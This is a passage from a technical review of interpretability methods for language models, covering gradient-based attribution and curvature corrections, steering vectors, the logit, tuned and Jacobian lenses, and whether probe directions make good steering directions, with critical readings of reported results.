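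The improvement can be large. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the faithfulness of circuits for subject-verb agreement, meaning how much of the full model's performance each circuit reproduces alone. At about 250 connections, the circuits from EAP-IG and from real patches did well, but the circuit from single gradients did poorly. The single-gradient circuit had probably missed one crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP module. It still shared more connections with the real-patch circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, so judging the estimates by overlap alone would have favored the worse method.

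Later benchmarks support gradient methods in general but not every refinement of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of locating circuits and found that attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask over components performed best. The circuit-discovery toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also offers EAP-GP, which replaces EAP-IG's straight path with one meant to avoid regions where the gradient saturates, but requires roughly twice the computation for the same number of steps.

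EAP-GP, whose path takes more compute than EAP-IG's, did much worse in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). The paper measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better, on the task of choosing the right name in a sentence. EAP-IG scored 0.87 on a standard model and 0.60 on an adversarially trained one, while EAP-GP scored −0.97 and −0.70. Zhang and Wang list EAP-GP among the methods that improve faithfulness, so its low scores may be specific to these models or this implementation.

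Other researchers have moved away from path averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which blocks the gradient through some nonlinear parts during the backward pass, and finds that it works well for connections between large modules. The paper also notes that EAP-IG with one step differs from the ordinary single-gradient method because it takes its gradient at the corrupted input instead of the original one. In the normalisation example, that is the difference between 0.35 and 1.00. In September 2026, the top method for connections on the *MIB* leaderboard was one that learns its attributions by training, described in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026).

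Zhang and Wang object that EAP-IG moves all components together, so a component's score mixes its own effect with its interactions with others. This matters less in steering attribution, because the later features that respond to a push really do change together. The exact share of feature $i$ is

$$\int_0^\alpha \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{df_i}{ds}\,ds$$

and, with the remainder for what the features miss, the shares add up to the whole steering effect instead of only its initial slope. A feature that is off at zero strength can now receive a share if the push switches it on.

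The EAP-IG formula only approximates this integral, because it multiplies the feature's total change by the average gradient. Suppose a feature stays at 0 for the first half of the push and then rises to 1, and the score's derivative with respect to the feature is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second. The feature's exact share is 2. EAP-IG gives 1, because its average includes the gradient from the first half, when the feature wasn't changing. Using only the gradient at the start gives 0.

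### Adding a curvature term

Zhang and Wang's own correction stays at the starting point and keeps one more term of the Taylor series. For steering, the corrected estimate is

$$\alpha\,\nabla m \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

The software can compute the vector $Hv$ without writing out the matrix $H$. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$ and differentiates the result once more. On GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the correction took just under three times as long as the plain estimate. Zhang and Wang divide long pushes into $K$ equal parts and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each part. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

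They tested the corrections on patches to attention heads. The table uses the same error measure as their earlier results, in percent.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One curvature term | Curvature in five parts | Ten gradients along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
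| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

A single curvature term improved the estimate on thirteen of the fourteen combinations of model and task. It more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the name-choosing task, because the push was too long for a second-order formula to be accurate. The paper counts five curvature parts and ten path gradients as equal compute, and their errors were statistically indistinguishable on seven of the nine tasks where both were tested.

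The remaining errors on factual recall are puzzling because the path average moves one head at a time here, so it should converge on the measured effect as gradients are added. But when Pythia-410M chose names, the error was 17.3% with 10 gradients and 18.5% with 35. More gradients didn't reduce the error, so curvature is probably not the cause. The estimate and the measurement may differ in some other way, and the same could be true of the 40% error that remains on Gemma's factual recall.

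Changing the whole residual stream is closer to what steering does. In those tests, one curvature term reduced the median error from 45.4% to 13.6% on Pythia-410M and from 42.1% to 14.2% on GPT-2. However, the changes tested were those that a different input token produces, and steering vectors can be many times longer.

Zhang and Wang omitted AtP\* from their main comparison but tested their own version of it on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. For attention heads, the median error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% with AtP\* and to 1.0% with the curvature term. This is some evidence that the curvature term predicts the size of effects better than AtP\* does. However, their description of GradDrop differs from the original method, so the test may understate how accurate AtP\* is.

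They also use the curvature as a warning sign, with a reliability score equal to the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score can also miss errors. In the normalisation example, the curvature at zero strength is exactly zero, so the correction leaves the estimate at 1.00 and the reliability score is 0, although the true effect is 0.71.

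For steering, the curvature term has the same drawback as the midpoint gradient. Each direction needs its own extra backward run on each prompt, which takes more compute than measuring the effect. Someone who wants the curvature can also get it from steered runs, since for small $\alpha$

$$v^\top H v \approx \frac{E(\alpha) + E(-\alpha)}{\alpha^2}$$

The compute comparison in circuit discovery has the same weakness. Zhang and Wang estimate that path averages for each head of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward runs per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Yet the model has 1,024 heads, so patching every head takes only 1,024 forward runs per prompt and gives the exact answer. Their correction avoids this problem because it handles all heads in one batch. But if the software multiplies $H$ by the changes in all heads at once, each head's correction also includes its interactions with the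 others.

### Curvature shared across directions

A correction would keep the savings of the gradient estimate if many directions could reuse it. The Hessian makes this possible, because it is a property of the model and the prompts. Let $e_i$ be its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which it acts as simple multiplication, and $\lambda_i$ the multipliers (eigenvalues). If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, then

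$$v^\top H v \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot v)^2$$

and each new direction needs only a few dot products. The table compares the compute for 16,384 directions and 100 prompts at one strength, again counting a backward run as two forward runs.

| Method | Equivalent forward runs |
|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 300 |
| Gradient estimate plus shared curvature | about 3,200 |
| Steered run for every direction | 1.6 million |
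| Curvature term for every direction | at least 3.3 million |
| Midpoint gradient for every direction | 4.9 million |

The figure for shared curvature uses the settings of *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, which computes 40 Hessian-vector products on 12 prompts and gets each product from the difference between two gradients. This takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. The paper uses the eigenvectors to repair steering vectors, not to predict steering effects, so it doesn't measure whether the small amount of compute listed in the table makes the estimate more accurate.

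The paper defines a steering Hessian as the second derivative, with respect to the steering vector, of a loss averaged over prompts. The loss is the negative log-probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The matrix splits into two parts:

$$H_{\text{steer}} = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla^2 z_j\,\Big]$$

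Here $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits $z_j$, $p$ is the vector of steered next-token probabilities, and $y_j$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The Gauss-Newton part, which contains $J$ twice, comes from the output softmax and can't be negative. The sum over tokens comes from the curvature of the later layers.

According to the paper, the Gauss-Newton part usually dominates. But a logit difference, which is a common case, doesn't pass through the softmax, so its Hessian has no Gauss-Newton part and comes entirely from the curvature of the later layers. That would limit how useful these eigenvectors are for logit differences.

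The experiments covered four behaviours and three layers in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for 36 conditions in total. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue found, in absolute value, ranged from 50 to 3,727. At the upper end, the loss bends 3,727 times as sharply along one direction as along another. The exact values depend on how long the search runs, because a longer search finds smaller eigenvalues. In one condition, increasing the number of iterations from 20 to 80 raised the condition number from 766 to 1,488.

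The reversals described earlier, which occurred in all 36 conditions, came from steering with the part of the mean difference along the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled to full length. The control weakens this result because random directions also reversed 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, and the sharp directions reversed no more than 86% in 19 of the 36. The paper defines an input as reversed if the steered model gives the unwanted token more probability than the wanted one, so a prompt for which the unwanted token was already more probable would count as reversed even if the vector did nothing.

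The part of the mean difference along these sharp directions makes up only 1–5% of its squared length. The more useful finding is that subtracting this part barely changes the effect on the first token, but the difference grows as the model writes. On Llama, subtracting it reduced the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions by a factor of three to four.

The cleaned vector also produced more positive text than the original in all nine sentiment conditions. On one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the sycophancy test, where the model should correct a user's misconception, the original vector often made the model less honest. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all ten conditions. In a repeat with 200 completions per condition, the gains ranged from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

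Both vectors ran at the same strength, so part of the gain on sycophancy may come from the cleaned vector having a weaker effect. Weakening a vector that pushes behaviour the wrong way can improve the score. This explanation fits the sentiment scores less well, because there the cleaned vector produced more of the intended behaviour. Comparing each vector at its own best strength would show whether cleaning improves the vector or only weakens it.

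### Using curvature to choose the direction

*FishBack* uses shared curvature to reduce side effects. To second order, adding a vector $d$ to the activation changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top G\,d, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian to the final activation and $F$ (the Fisher information of the softmax) measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to changes there. $G$ is a Gauss-Newton matrix like the one in the steering Hessian. If $q$ is the gradient of a concept score, the vector that raises the score by $\rho$ to first order with the least divergence is

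$$d = \rho\,\frac{G^{-1}q}{q^\top G^{-1}q}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, with $q = (1, 1)$, $\rho = 1$ and a diagonal $G$ with entries 4 and 1. Steering along the gradient gives $d = (0.5, 0.5)$ and a divergence of 0.625. The formula gives $d = (0.2, 0.8)$, which has the same first-order effect on the concept but a divergence of 0.4, because it moves less along the dimension to which the output is more sensitive.

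The paper guarantees the quadratic formula for the divergence only up to a radius of $\eta\lambda_{\min}/2C$, or a fixed reference length if that is shorter. Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ among the allowed directions, and $\eta$ and $C$ are the tolerance and error bound introduced earlier. In tests on small synthetic models, the median push was 82 to 1,183 times as long as the radius, yet the directions chosen from local curvature had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 to the direction that minimises the actual divergence. Local curvature can thus identify a good direction at strengths where the paper's bound no longer guarantees the size of the effect, although these models were much simpler than a transformer.

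On real models, the researchers steered towards three verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and measured the divergence among unrelated tokens when each method changed the concept's probability by the same amount. Following the gradient without the curvature caused a median of 1.30 times as much divergence as *FishBack* on GPT-2. At early and middle layers, the ratio was 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B, but *FishBack*'s advantage mostly disappeared at the deepest layers tested in these two models. The comparisons exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target, and *FishBack* reached only 68–75% of targets on Qwen.

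The method takes much more compute than a fixed steering vector. For each prompt and concept on the larger models, the paper reports about 280 forward passes through the layers above the push, plus about two for each of 30 steering steps. The 280 appears to leave out the backward passes. The initial calculation takes 140 products with $G$, each using two forward passes and one backward pass, so it is closer to 560 forward passes if a backward pass counts as two.

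On the larger models, recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate, even though the slope changes as the activation moves. The paper attributes this to errors in re-estimating the Jacobian, which outweighed the benefit of having a current one. The method therefore computes $J$ once at the unsteered activation and updates only $F$ and the gradient $q$. On GPT-2, where the researchers could compute the Jacobian exactly, they recomputed it at every step.

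### Steering along a curve

The methods so far all move the activation in straight lines, though some change direction between steps. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) moves it along a curve that follows the shape of the model's activations. The method uses kernel principal component analysis, which maps activations through a quadratic or cubic function into a space where a curved arrangement can become straight. It shifts the activation along the mean difference in that space, maps it back approximately, and adds back the part that the mapping lost.

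One test for curvature trains autoencoders on activations and divides the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the autoencoder's codes for the same points. Many ratios were well above 1, but this alone doesn't prove that the activations are curved, because the two distances use different coordinates. A flat set of activations encoded at half its real scale would give a ratio of 2 everywhere.

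The synthetic tests are easier to interpret, because Raval and colleagues set the curvature themselves by placing two classes of points on spheres of different sizes. On strongly curved spheres, linear steering left points about three times as far from the surface as curved steering did. They also report that curved steering controlled behaviour better than linear steering on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

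Better control does not imply that a gradient predicts the effect better. If $h(s)$ is the curved path, the second derivative of the output score along it is

$$h'(s)^\top H\,h'(s) + \nabla m \cdot h''(s)$$

The term with $h''$ comes from the bend in the path and is zero when the path is straight. It can cancel the curvature of the score or add to it. The starting direction $h'(0)$ also depends on the activation, so a researcher has to compute it for each prompt before taking the dot product with the gradient.

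## Does the logit lens predict where and along which direction steering works?

The logit lens takes less compute than the gradient estimate, whereas the corrections described so far all take more. It scores a direction for a given word with one dot product, without a backward pass or a prompt. It does this by skipping every layer between the push and the output, so its accuracy depends on how much those layers matter.

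### One path out of thousands

Let $B_k$ be the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. A small change that enters layer $k$ then comes out multiplied by $I + B_k$, where the identity matrix $I$ leaves a vector as it is. For a push after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the Jacobian to the final activation is

$$J = (I + B_L)\cdots(I + B_{\ell+1}) = I + \sum_k B_k + \sum_{j>k} B_j B_k + \dots$$

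Each term is one path to the output. $I$ is the direct path along the residual stream, $B_k$ goes through layer $k$ alone, and $B_jB_k$ goes through layers $j$ and $k$. Halfway through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, 13 layers remain, so the product expands into $2^{13}$, or 8,192, terms, of which the logit lens keeps only $I$.

With $J = I$, the estimated effect on the logit of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\alpha\, u_t \cdot v}{\sigma}$$

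Here $u_t$ is the token's row of the output matrix, multiplied by the final normalisation's learned scale factors, and $\sigma$ is the number that normalisation divides the final activation by. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the same vectors $u_t$ and holds $\sigma$ fixed, which ignores the push's effect on the activation's length. On a given prompt $\sigma$ is the same for every direction, so directions can be ranked by $u_t \cdot v$ alone.

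Suppose each later layer strengthens a push's effect on a logit difference by 10%. The true slope is then 1.21 times the logit-lens estimate with two layers left and 3.45 times the estimate with 13 left. If each layer instead weakens the effect by 10%, the ratios are 0.81 and 0.25.

Measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this pattern. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares $u_t$ with $J^\top u_t$, the vector that results when an averaged Jacobian replaces the identity. Their cosine similarity was near zero over the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 a little past the middle, and approached 1 in the last few layers. To first order and averaged over contexts, this cosine is the effect of pushing along $u_t$ as a fraction of the effect of the best push of the same length.

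Even a single remaining layer can change a steering vector's effect. Sinii and colleagues found that their vector for the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B works partly by the direct path and partly through the last layer's MLP. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports that some late attention heads in Gemma had no direct effect on the sign the model wrote, but disabling them changed how strongly the model preferred that sign, because later MLPs respond to their output.

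The direct path also stays within a single token position. If a researcher adds a vector only to the prompt, it can affect the answer only through attention, and the logit lens estimates that effect as zero. The effect was entirely indirect in one experiment with Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers added a vector for "lightning" to the user's message. The model later reported a thought about lightning when asked, without having said the word earlier in its reply.

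### Scoring a direction or reading an activation

Researchers apply the logit lens both to steering directions and to unsteered activations. For a direction $v$, it gives each token a score that roughly estimates the effect of steering along $v$. For an unsteered activation, it gives the words that the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. This second calculation does not involve a steering direction, so it cannot estimate the effect of any particular one, but it might still indicate which concepts can be steered, or at which layer.

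For mean-difference vectors, applying the logit lens to the steering vector is connected to applying it to activations. Let $d$ be the average activation on prompts whose answer is "Spanish" minus the average on prompts with other answers. Ignoring normalisation, the score $u_t \cdot d$ for "Spanish" equals the word's average logit-lens score on the first group minus its average on the second. So if the logit lens scores "Spanish" higher on average for the first group at some layer, $u_t \cdot d$ is positive at that layer.

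### Which concepts can be steered?

Billa tested both uses. The main measure, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first at a given layer. Billa combines it with two others to form the Linear Accessibility Profile. The probe gap is the gain in accuracy when a small trained network adjusts the activation before the logit lens is applied, so it estimates how much information the activation holds in a form the output matrix can't use directly. Perturbation sensitivity is how far the logits move per unit length of a tiny random change to the activation.

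Across five varied sets of prompts, including arithmetic and geography, accuracy and the steering effect had a rank correlation of only 0.18. The sets differed in their templates and number of possible answers, so to compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and solid or liquid. Each answer had about 88 prompts. At every layer, Billa computed the mean difference for one answer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and measured the rise in the target word's probability.

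The table gives the rank correlation between a family's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer and its largest rise in probability. Steering results were available for 24 families on Gemma and 23 on the other models.

| Model | All families | Families with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1 | Number above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
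| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

A floor effect inflates the correlations in the first column. On Gemma, half of the families have both an accuracy and a steering effect near zero, and these alone produce a high correlation. Among the remaining families, 12 on Gemma and 9 on Pythia, the relationship is loose, and with so few families, correlations of about 0.5 aren't distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. On Gemma, for instance, steering raised the target word's probability by 0.04 for "plant or animal", which had an accuracy of 0.49, and by 0.15 for "solid or liquid", which had an accuracy of only 0.21. Billa describes the correlation above the floor as stronger on larger models, but the smallest of the five models has the highest value, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

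Accuracy measured on one model also predicts steering on another. Gemma's accuracies correlated at 0.88 with the steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B, almost as strongly as Llama's own accuracies did. Billa sees this as a practical advantage, because a researcher can screen concepts on a small model. But the correlation also suggests that $A_{\text{lin}}$ mostly measures how readily language models in general produce the answer to a given kind of prompt. Consistent with this, Gemma's accuracy at the best layer on the five original sets was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts it answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on those it got wrong. A researcher could try the model's ordinary accuracy as a simpler predictor.

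Billa reports that steering failed for two concepts with a moderate $A_{\text{lin}}$. For "even or odd", steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The projected direction explains this failure, because the target word ranked below 13,000th when the mean difference was projected onto the vocabulary. For "he or she", the direction did point to "she", and Billa attributes the failure to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left little room for a rise. That explanation is weak, because a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, and the curve from logit to probability is close to its steepest there. It is also unclear whether steering failed, since Billa gives the rise as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another.

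### Is the readout additive?

Scoring the direction itself predicted the steering effect less well than reading unsteered activations did. The target word's projected score correlated with the effect at 0.73 on Gemma, 0.78 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.84 on Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for $A_{\text{lin}}$ on the same three models. This is surprising because the projected score uses the vector that Billa added.

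Normalisation may be part of the reason. The projected score relies on the approximation mentioned earlier, $C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$, with $C$ as normalisation followed by the output matrix. If normalisation only divides by length and applies fixed scale factors, the exact relation is

$$C(h + d) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h + d\rVert}\,C(h) + \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert h + d\rVert}\,C(d)$$

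The steered logits are a weighted sum of the readings of $h$ and $d$, and the weights depend on the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose $d$ is half as long as $h$ and perpendicular to it, the unsteered logit difference is −4, and the reading of $d$ alone is +6. The additive formula gives +2, which would put the target word ahead. The correct weights are 0.89 and 0.45, which give −0.9, so the target word is still behind.

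For directions of equal length at the same angle to $h$, the weights are the same, so $C(d)$ still ranks the directions correctly for the direct path. Otherwise the correct ranking also depends on $\lVert d\rVert$, which $C(d)$ discards. Billa's mean differences varied greatly in length, from 2.4 to 149 among the ten concepts whose lengths on Gemma appear in the paper. Across those ten, the rank correlation with the steering effect is 0.68 for length alone and 0.55 for $A_{\text{lin}}$. Ten concepts are too few to call length the better predictor, but some of the concepts at the floor may have failed to steer because their vectors were so short.

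### Choosing a layer, with and without training

To test layer choice, Billa returned to the five varied sets of prompts and also tried the tuned lens, which replaces the identity with a trained matrix and constant vector for each layer. Training makes the reading at each layer match the model's final next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The table gives the layer of Gemma-2-2B (numbered 0 to 25) at which each lens was most accurate, and the steering effect there as a percentage of the effect at the best layer.

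| Prompts | Best layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens identified a good layer for four of the five sets, and for all five once Billa excluded the last layer. However, the much simpler rule of always steering at layer 24 does nearly as well, achieving at least 99% of the best effect on three sets, 92% on arithmetic and 79% on geography. The evidence is also limited for analogies and word transformations, because their vectors came from only three and four prompts with the target answer, respectively.

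Depth is a serious confounder because both accuracy and the steering effect rise towards the end of the network. Across Gemma's layers, their rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the prompt set. After Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 130 pairs of layer and prompt set amount to far fewer independent tests.

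Perturbation sensitivity, which doesn't involve the answer words, was an even better predictor of where steering worked on arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.99. Steering was least effective at the layers where a random push moved the logits most. This may partly be because activations grow longer with depth, and a push of fixed length rotates a long activation less than a short one.

The tuned lens's training objective explains its poor choices better than Billa's claim that the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses. That claim is true only of the direct path, because a steered activation still has to pass through the remaining layers. In training, the tuned lens learns to use any sign of the coming answer, including signs that have no causal effect on it, so it can become accurate several layers before a push towards the answer word has much effect. *Verbalizable Representations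 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same tendency, which it describes as skipping ahead to the output.

That paper also found that in early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the constant vector. This vector is the same with and without steering, so it doesn't affect a direction's score.

At the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's output exactly, because no layers are left to skip. But on Qwen2.5-1.5B it got only 0.2% of the geography prompts right there, while the tuned lens got 57.6%. Billa attributes this to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the activation, but the model itself applies that normalisation to the last layer's activation. The code may have normalised the activation again after the software had already done so, though this is a guess.

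### Do lens readings transfer to other models?

Billa's pattern held on several model families. The correlation between accuracy and steering across concepts was weaker in small models, at 0.42 for Pythia with 160 million parameters compared with 0.86 for the version with 6.9 billion. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

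DoLa, which changes a model's output without a steering vector, is an example of a lens-based technique that can fail to transfer. For each new token, it applies the logit lens to earlier layers, picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, and favours words whose probability has risen between the two. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges gradually across layers, so a late rise should mark a true answer.

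*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, with its settings tuned for each one, and measured how often the model gave the true answer to a multiple-choice question the highest probability. DoLa raised this share from 26% to 32% on the first Llama model and from 23% to 26% on Pythia-6.9B. Five other models didn't change, and three got worse, including Qwen2-72B, which fell from 44% to 39%.

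In layer-by-layer plots of logit-lens probabilities, the true and false answers began to rise at the same late layer. This is compatible with Billa's results, because the layer where answer words appear may be a good place to steer towards one of them even if the logit lens doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones there.

### Why can steering work where the lens shows nothing?

At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero for all five sets of prompts, and adding the mean difference had almost no effect. Billa similarly found that steering prompts about London towards "Paris" at layer 13 didn't change the text, while doing so at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

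In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found nearly the opposite for function vectors, which are mean differences taken from prompts with worked examples of a task. Steering accuracy matched or exceeded logit-lens accuracy for every task on every model, by as much as 0.91, although Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens failed. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the logit lens could recover the answer only at layers 28 to 32. In 14 cases steering worked and the logit lens failed, and a simplified tuned lens closed the gap in only one of them.

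The two studies steer with different kinds of content. Billa's vectors separate prompts by their answer, so steering with them has to promote a particular word, which the direct path can do. A function vector represents a task, such as converting a verb to the past tense. No single output word corresponds to it, and later layers have to apply it to the verb in the prompt. Adding the vector at layer 24 would leave them almost no opportunity to do so. The vectors' length may also matter. Billa tested factual prompts with mean differences at their natural length, which was far too short to have much effect in the task-vector experiments described earlier. The null results at the middle layer therefore don't prove that a longer vector would fail there.

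Behavioural directions, such as those for refusal, resemble tasks more than answers, because refusing affects a whole reply and the model may express it in many ways. Billa steered refusal successfully at layers 8 to 15 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. But the measure that tracked success was how well the direction separated harmful from harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't test the logit lens.

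Some of the indirect paths are easy to calculate. An attention head takes a weighted average of the activations at different positions and multiplies it by two fixed matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. If $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$, adding $\alpha v$ at every position gives

$$W_O W_V \sum_j a_j (h_j + \alpha v) = W_O W_V \sum_j a_j h_j + \alpha\, W_O W_V v$$

because the weights sum to 1. Apart from the rescaling by the normalisation at the head's input, the last term is the same on every prompt, whatever the head attends to. A direction $v$ that favours no word can thus become a vector $W_O W_V v$ that does.

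*What Drives Representation Steering?* applies the logit lens to these transformed vectors for refusal steering on Gemma-2-2B. Two of the steering methods it compares gave interpretable words in the same late heads, while a third did not. Some heads turned the vector towards the opposite concept, so the sign of the total effect can't be read from one head. The paper found that steering acts mainly through these value paths, the MLPs and the output matrix.

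Failing to recover an answer with the logit lens at a middle layer is therefore poor evidence against steering there. Recovering one is more informative, because only three of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model had an answer that the logit lens could recover but steering couldn't produce.

### What does an averaged Jacobian add?

*Verbalizable Representations* builds its lens from Jacobians, so the lens includes the indirect paths to first order. The paper averages the effect of each position on itself and every later position, which covers the routes through attention that the logit lens misses.

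The Jacobian-lens vector $J^\top u_t$ is the average gradient of $u_t \cdot h_{\text{final}}$, so computing it takes only one backward pass per prompt. Computing the whole matrix $J$ for Gemma-2-2B takes 2,304 backward passes per prompt, which is worthwhile only if a researcher wants vectors for many words. A small sample of prompts may be enough, since a Jacobian lens fitted on ten prompts revealed the intermediate steps of a calculation better than the logit lens did.

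Jacobian-lens vectors also work better for changing the model's behaviour. The researchers gave the model problems with an unstated intermediate step and removed the activation's component along the vector for that step. On problems that chain several facts, this changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, with Jacobian-lens vectors as with logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the answer more often with Jacobian-lens vectors. Barez and colleagues go further and write that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions. That seems too strong, given how well the logit lens picked late layers for Billa.

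In most layers, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word from an unsteered activation. It is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *U-Space* (2026), which uses an averaged Jacobian to study models' uncertainty, got its best results in middle-to-late layers, and a variant designed to read earlier layers more cleanly didn't help on its task.

Murphy and Brostow tested the vectors as first-order predictions of steering on 19 language models. For each of 300 words, they scaled the word's vector to the length of a typical activation and added it just past the middle of the network. In 18 of the models, this made the word the most likely next token for 92% to 100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B, it worked for only 52% of the words, but steering at a later layer raised this to 98.7%.

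They then compared the shifts in the log-probabilities of all the other words with the first-order prediction, which is the dot product of each word's vector with the push. They first subtracted the average shift for each push and for each word, so that words that rise under any push couldn't inflate the result. The average rank correlation was 0.70, against at most 0.04 when they shuffled the words. The predicted ranking held up fairly well even though pushes this long are far outside the range where the slope is exact, but a rank correlation doesn't test the predicted sizes of the shifts.

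Murphy and Brostow also tried the identity version when they transferred steering vectors between models, which gives some indirect evidence about depth. They compared the side effects of a transferred vector with those of the receiving model's own vector. With plain output-matrix rows, the rank correlation was 0.68 in the middle of the network but only 0.44–0.48 at 20–33% depth. With Jacobian-lens vectors, it was at least 0.85 at those early layers.

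## Does a good probe direction make a good steering direction?

The logit lens scores a direction by the words it favours. Probing also takes little compute, and scores a direction by how well it detects a concept in the model's activations. Researchers often train a probe and then steer with its weights, assuming that a direction that detects a concept well will also produce it.

A push of length $\alpha$ along a probe's weights $w$ always raises the probe's own score, by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output score, the first-order effect on the output is

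$$\alpha\,\frac{g \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is zero if $g$ and $w$ are perpendicular and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact rise in the probe's score to set the steering strength. For each prompt and layer, it solves for the push that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999, or to 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. The method reached its target in 100% of cases on four datasets, but the formula nearly guarantees this. Gao and colleagues point out that reaching the target doesn't ensure good text, so they also had a language model judge 300 steered film-related outputs with the steering method hidden. Their probe directions controlled sentiment better than those of another probe-based method, at similar text quality. The comparison did not include the mean difference.

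### The best detector and the mean difference

Suppose that activations with and without a concept follow two normal distributions whose averages differ by $\Delta\mu$. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. The two classes' average probe scores then differ by $w \cdot \Delta\mu$. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the scores within a class gives the separation

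$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Here it equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the best detector is the direction with the largest $d'$. Setting the derivative of $\log d'$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\Delta\mu}{w \cdot \Delta\mu} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

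Both denominators are scalars, so $\Sigma w$ must be parallel to $\Delta\mu$, which gives the Fisher discriminant, $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. It points in the same direction as the mean difference only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in all directions.

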